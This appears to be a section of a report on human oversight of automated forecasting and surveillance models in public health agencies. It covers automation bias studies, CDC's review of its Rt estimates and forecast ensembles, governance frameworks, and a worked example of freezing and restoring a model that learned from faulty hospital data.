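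The 54-fold improvement is in the number of events recorded per minute, not the number of outbreaks found. A few people in the group that built the system recorded these events, which included data faults. According to the paper's abstract, the comparison was with alert-based methods, but the slow baseline was the dashboard that reviewers had gone back to after giving up on alerts. No separate group used the old method at the same time.

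Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers never had to correct a record in the new system but had made at least three corrections with the prototype. This is encouraging, although reviewers may have missed some mistakes. A second check provides better evidence because it found that the linked events matched notable public health events.

People still had to interpret the results. In about 14% of the events, the software picked out a point that was only near the real problem, and a reviewer had to find the problem itself. Reviewers may also trust the ranking too much and stop after several uninteresting rows, even if something important is further down. Joshi and colleagues think events that nobody looks at are far more common than events that reviewers misjudge.

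An agency could estimate how many events it misses by having staff check a few low-ranked points at random, though a useful estimate would take time. If 300 random checks found no events, the agency could be 95% confident that events made up less than about 1% of the unread points. With 970 unread points a day, that could still mean almost ten missed events daily.

### Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

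Even when people look at the relevant output, they may accept a wrong answer because a computer produced it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

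| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working AI tool, and they chose the 30% error rate, so the figures don't predict how often staff would miss errors in practice.

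The effect was smaller in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents. The residents chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates made newer residents' diagnoses much worse but had little effect on those of advanced residents.

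Warnings and explanations may not be enough to stop people from following a system's wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers.

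These experiments tested clinicians, mostly with medical images, so they are only indirect evidence about epidemiologists. But there is reason to expect similar problems with forecasts, because an epidemiologist reviewing a forecast of next month's admissions can't yet check it against the actual numbers, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again.

An agency can measure how seeing an AI result changes its reviewers' judgements. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first judgement, the AI result and the final decision. Suppose epidemiologists assess 200 alerts before seeing the model's rating, and 150 of their judgements are right. After seeing the rating, they correct 24 mistakes but change 14 correct judgements to wrong ones, so they finish with 160 right. The tool has helped overall, but the agency should find out what those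 14 cases have in common.

Staff can also practise on planted errors. If they catch 6 of 20, the agency shouldn't count on human review as its main protection, even though the 95% interval for their detection rate is wide (roughly 12% to 54%). *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* recommends regular exercises without the software, so that staff can still interpret raw data themselves.

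### When the reviewer takes the blame

Suppose an agency gives one epidemiologist half an hour to approve 200 forecasts, which leaves nine seconds for each. If a bad forecast gets through, the records will show that a person approved it, even though nobody could have checked it properly. In *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) warn of this "moral crumple zone", where the human operator takes the blame. They argue that oversight is meaningful only if people have a real capacity to question, override and interrupt the system.

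The objection is a good reason to reject nominal review, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who has enough time and the power to stop an update. People and organizations should be responsible for what they control. If a vendor changes a model without notice, the vendor should answer for it. If an agency allows automatic updates because nobody has time to read them, the official who approved the limits should answer for them, not the analyst on duty.

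Analysts also face a subtler pressure to approve forecasts, because they may have to explain a visible delay if they stop a correct one but can blame the model if they approve a wrong one. Agencies should therefore protect staff who stop a system for a sensible reason, even if the system was right.

### Two proposals for public health agencies

Two frameworks from 2026 offer more specific advice. Campbell and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins, propose a six-phase process for emergencies in which governors and other elected officials make the decisions: define the problem, develop the model, build it into the agency's work, use it, monitor it, and afterwards review what happened. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) groups the abilities an agency needs all year into governance, data, public participation, and oversight of a system from first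 test to retirement.

| | Campbell and colleagues | Zahid and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Officials keep final authority, with clear rules for overriding the model | The agency names who is responsible at each stage and keeps an inventory of its AI systems |
| If performance falls | Automatic warnings, expert review and incident reports | Thresholds chosen in advance for retraining, suspension, outside review or replacement |
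| After an emergency or failure | A review of what worked, what failed and who was affected | Records of lessons learned and a plan for retiring the system |
| Evidence | An invented flu season | Ratings from nine experts and invented scenarios |

In the Johns Hopkins example, a new flu strain makes a model underestimate hospital demand, and human reviewers catch the error within 48 hours. The 48-hour figure is part of the example and was not measured. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that reviewers would always catch such errors that quickly.

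Campbell and colleagues also suggest recording officials' disagreements with the model and using them in retraining. Recording them is sensible, but the agency should check each disagreement against what happened before using it to retrain the model. Otherwise, the model might match officials' opinions more often without becoming more accurate.

PH-RAIC has had a little more testing. Nine experts rated its contents, and in each area between 86% and 91% of their ratings were "relevant", above the 80% target. Zahid and colleagues also report that every practice passed a stricter test requiring eight of the nine experts to agree, but they report support from only seven for some practices. The ratings don't show that agencies following the framework catch more errors, and Zahid and colleagues say that it still needs testing in real agencies.

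The proposals complement each other. The Johns Hopkins one is clearer about who decides in a crisis, and PH-RAIC is clearer about deciding in advance when to suspend a model. Neither gives numerical thresholds or explains how to restore a model that has learned from bad data.

### How CDC checks its estimates

CDC already uses several layers of review for its weekly estimates of whether COVID-19, flu and RSV are spreading. It estimates Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects, and classifies infections as growing if the probability that Rt exceeds 1 is above 90%.

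According to its *Behind the Model* page on epidemic trends, CDC uses emergency department visits to estimate Rt. Automated scans first check for odd changes in total visits, which could mean that a facility has stopped reporting or has just joined. Staff can then remove one or two strange values or leave out certain facilities. If the problem is widespread, they can withhold the area's estimate until someone fixes it.

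People also examine estimates that are unusually high, low or uncertain. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* says staff review the data by hand every week. If an area had no visits for a disease on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks, CDC marks the trend "Not Estimated". Leaving a gap on the map is less misleading than confidently showing a wrong trend.

CDC oversees the model behind these estimates by approving a version and then reviewing its outputs. Before replacing the model in June 2026, it compared the old and new versions on the 2024–25 season and found that the new one was at least as good at predicting one week ahead. It keeps its description of the earlier method in a public archive.

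According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), CDC announced a tool in October 2026 for identifying outbreak peaks. CDC said it could do this two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches for states, and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. The tool appears to be the same trends page, which had estimates for local areas by October 9, so the same review probably applies. The page estimates whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking, not the number of patients. CDC's published comparison of the two models doesn't test the timing of peaks, so it can't confirm that the tool identifies them earlier.

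CDC uses a different safeguard for its forecasts of hospital admissions. CDC's *Behind the Model* page on COVID-19 forecasts describes checks that each submission covers the right dates and has the right format. CDC then takes the median of the submitted forecasts, which barely moves if a few models go badly wrong. But all the models use the same hospital admissions data, so a fault in those data could push most of the forecasts in the same direction.

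In March 2022, faulty case counts from Nevada contained large spikes while cases were falling. Joshi and colleagues show that nobody caught the fault in time and that it distorted forecasts from several institutions.

#### Where the expertise is

Delphi's project involved three reviewers, three engineers and three specialists in statistical methods. A small health department is unlikely to have such a team, but it can get outside help. *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes a new centre at the University of Texas at Austin led by the biologist Lauren Ancel Meyers. CDC also publishes training material on forecasting, and it worked with New Mexico's health department to test whether its trend estimates detected COVID-19 surges early. University modellers can evaluate a model, but they may not know about recent local changes that affect the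 data, such as a change to a hospital's software.

### An emergency from first alarm to restored service

These safeguards could work together in the imaginary health department. Its flu model updates automatically every Wednesday, and staff check only whether every hospital has reported.

On Sunday, January 3, a hospital chain with 40% of the state's flu admissions installs new records software. The software counts only patients whose main diagnosis is flu, so it leaves out people admitted with pneumonia who also test positive for flu. The chain reports 200 admissions for the week instead of 400, so the state total is 800 instead of 1,000. The check finds nothing wrong because every hospital has reported.

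Admissions have risen by 10% from the previous week's total of 909, but they appear to have fallen by 12%. Early on Wednesday, January 13, the model learns from the false decline, and version 42 replaces version 41. The new version predicts 545 admissions for the week ending January 30, but there will be 1,331 if the true growth continues.

The epidemiologist on duty always writes down what the other data suggest before opening the forecast. If flu visits to emergency departments are up 10% and the model forecasts a steep fall in admissions, the epidemiologist can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the fault is in the model or the data.

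**Who may freeze updates.** The epidemiologist can hold the forecast and freeze the model without asking anyone, but restarting it takes two people. Freezing is deliberately easier because an unnecessary freeze usually does little harm. In the Perth study, monthly retraining was almost as accurate as weekly. A freeze could do harm if the data reflected a real change, such as a new variant, so the department must reconsider the freeze every two working days.

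**What replaces the model.** Restoring version 41 isn't enough, because the faulty count is still in its input. Removing the faulty count isn't enough either, because version 42 has already learned from it. Suppose each version simply continues the weekly growth rate it has learned, 10% for version 41 and −12% for version 42:

| Forecast for the week ending January 30 | Starting from the faulty count of 800 | Starting from the last trusted count of 909 |
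| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 42 | 545 | 545 |
| Version 41 | 1,065 | 1,331 |

Only the older version with the older data gives the right answer, but it now has to forecast four weeks ahead, and the department has tested it only up to three weeks. The department therefore publishes CDC's ensemble from January 6, which used data from before the fault and runs to January 23. CDC's new ensemble isn't a safe substitute, because the chain has sent CDC the same faulty counts.

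**What the department tells people.** An automatic feed has already sent version 42's forecast to six hospitals. The epidemiologist phones each of them, since they might otherwise send extra nurses home. The state epidemiologist approves a short public notice that a problem with hospital data has delayed the forecast, that flu is still increasing, that hospitals should keep their surge plans, and that the department will give an update on Friday.

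**How service returns.** The data manager compares each hospital group's count with the previous week's and finds that the chain's count has fallen by 45%. On Friday the chain confirms the cause and sends the correct figure. The model lead restores version 41, trains it on the corrected total of 1,000, and calls the result version 43. The new version predicts 1,100 admissions for the week ending January 16. The count that arrives the following Wednesday is close to that. One good forecast doesn't prove the model is accurate, but it is a sign that the fault is gone. The model lead and the state epidemiologist both approve the restart.

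The log records when each person acted and why, which versions and data were involved, who received the bad forecast, and what the department told them. Staff clearly mark the false count of 800 and keep it in the archive for future tests, but exclude it from training.

### The minimum an agency needs

This example requires four roles. A duty reviewer reads the forecasts and can freeze updates, and a data manager knows the hospitals and their reporting systems. A model lead can test and restore versions, and a senior official approves the limits and speaks to the public. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who know the subject from those trained to detect AI failures. The department needed both because the epidemiologist saw that the forecast was implausible and the model lead knew that it needed two repairs. In a small agency, one person can hold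 several roles, but two people should still approve a restart.

Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026), in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, recommend choosing two or three conditions in advance that automatically trigger a review. For the imaginary department, they could be:

| Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Weekly changes in admissions and emergency visits differ by more than 15 percentage points | Hold the forecast and freeze updates |
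| A large hospital group's count changes by more than 40% in a week | Don't let the model learn from the count until the data manager has checked it |
| Two outcomes in a row fall outside the 90% forecast range | Freeze updates and test the model |

The first two would have prevented the faulty update. The third is a backup for problems the others don't catch. If the ranges are well calibrated and misses are independent, the third would cause a false alarm about once in four 26-week seasons. Misses tend to cluster when flu changes quickly, so the real rate would be higher. These numbers are a starting point, and the department should test them on past seasons to see how often they would have interrupted good forecasts.

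The records should include each week's original data, every forecast, a copy of every version of the system, including any memory it uses, and the reasons for each approval, override and freeze. Without the saved copy of version 41, the department would have had to rebuild it during the emergency.

If a vendor runs the model, the contract should let the agency:

- freeze updates immediately, at any hour, without the vendor's consent
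- have an earlier version restored within a fixed time, such as four hours, and rehearse this twice a year
- receive notice before any change to the model, its data sources or the underlying language model
- keep its own copies of the forecasts, data and logs, including after the contract ends
- run an old version alongside a new one and publish the results

Small agencies could share much of this work. Several counties could pay for one model lead, use the same contract and planted-error exercises, and ask a university to test each version. The tests would be most useful if all the counties ran the same version, because separate copies that learn from local data soon become different systems. But one bad update would then affect every county at once, so they should agree on a fallback that doesn't depend on the shared model.

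Each county should still have someone who knows its hospitals and can stop its own forecast. A shared expert 200 miles away could restore version 41 in minutes but might never hear about the chain's new software.
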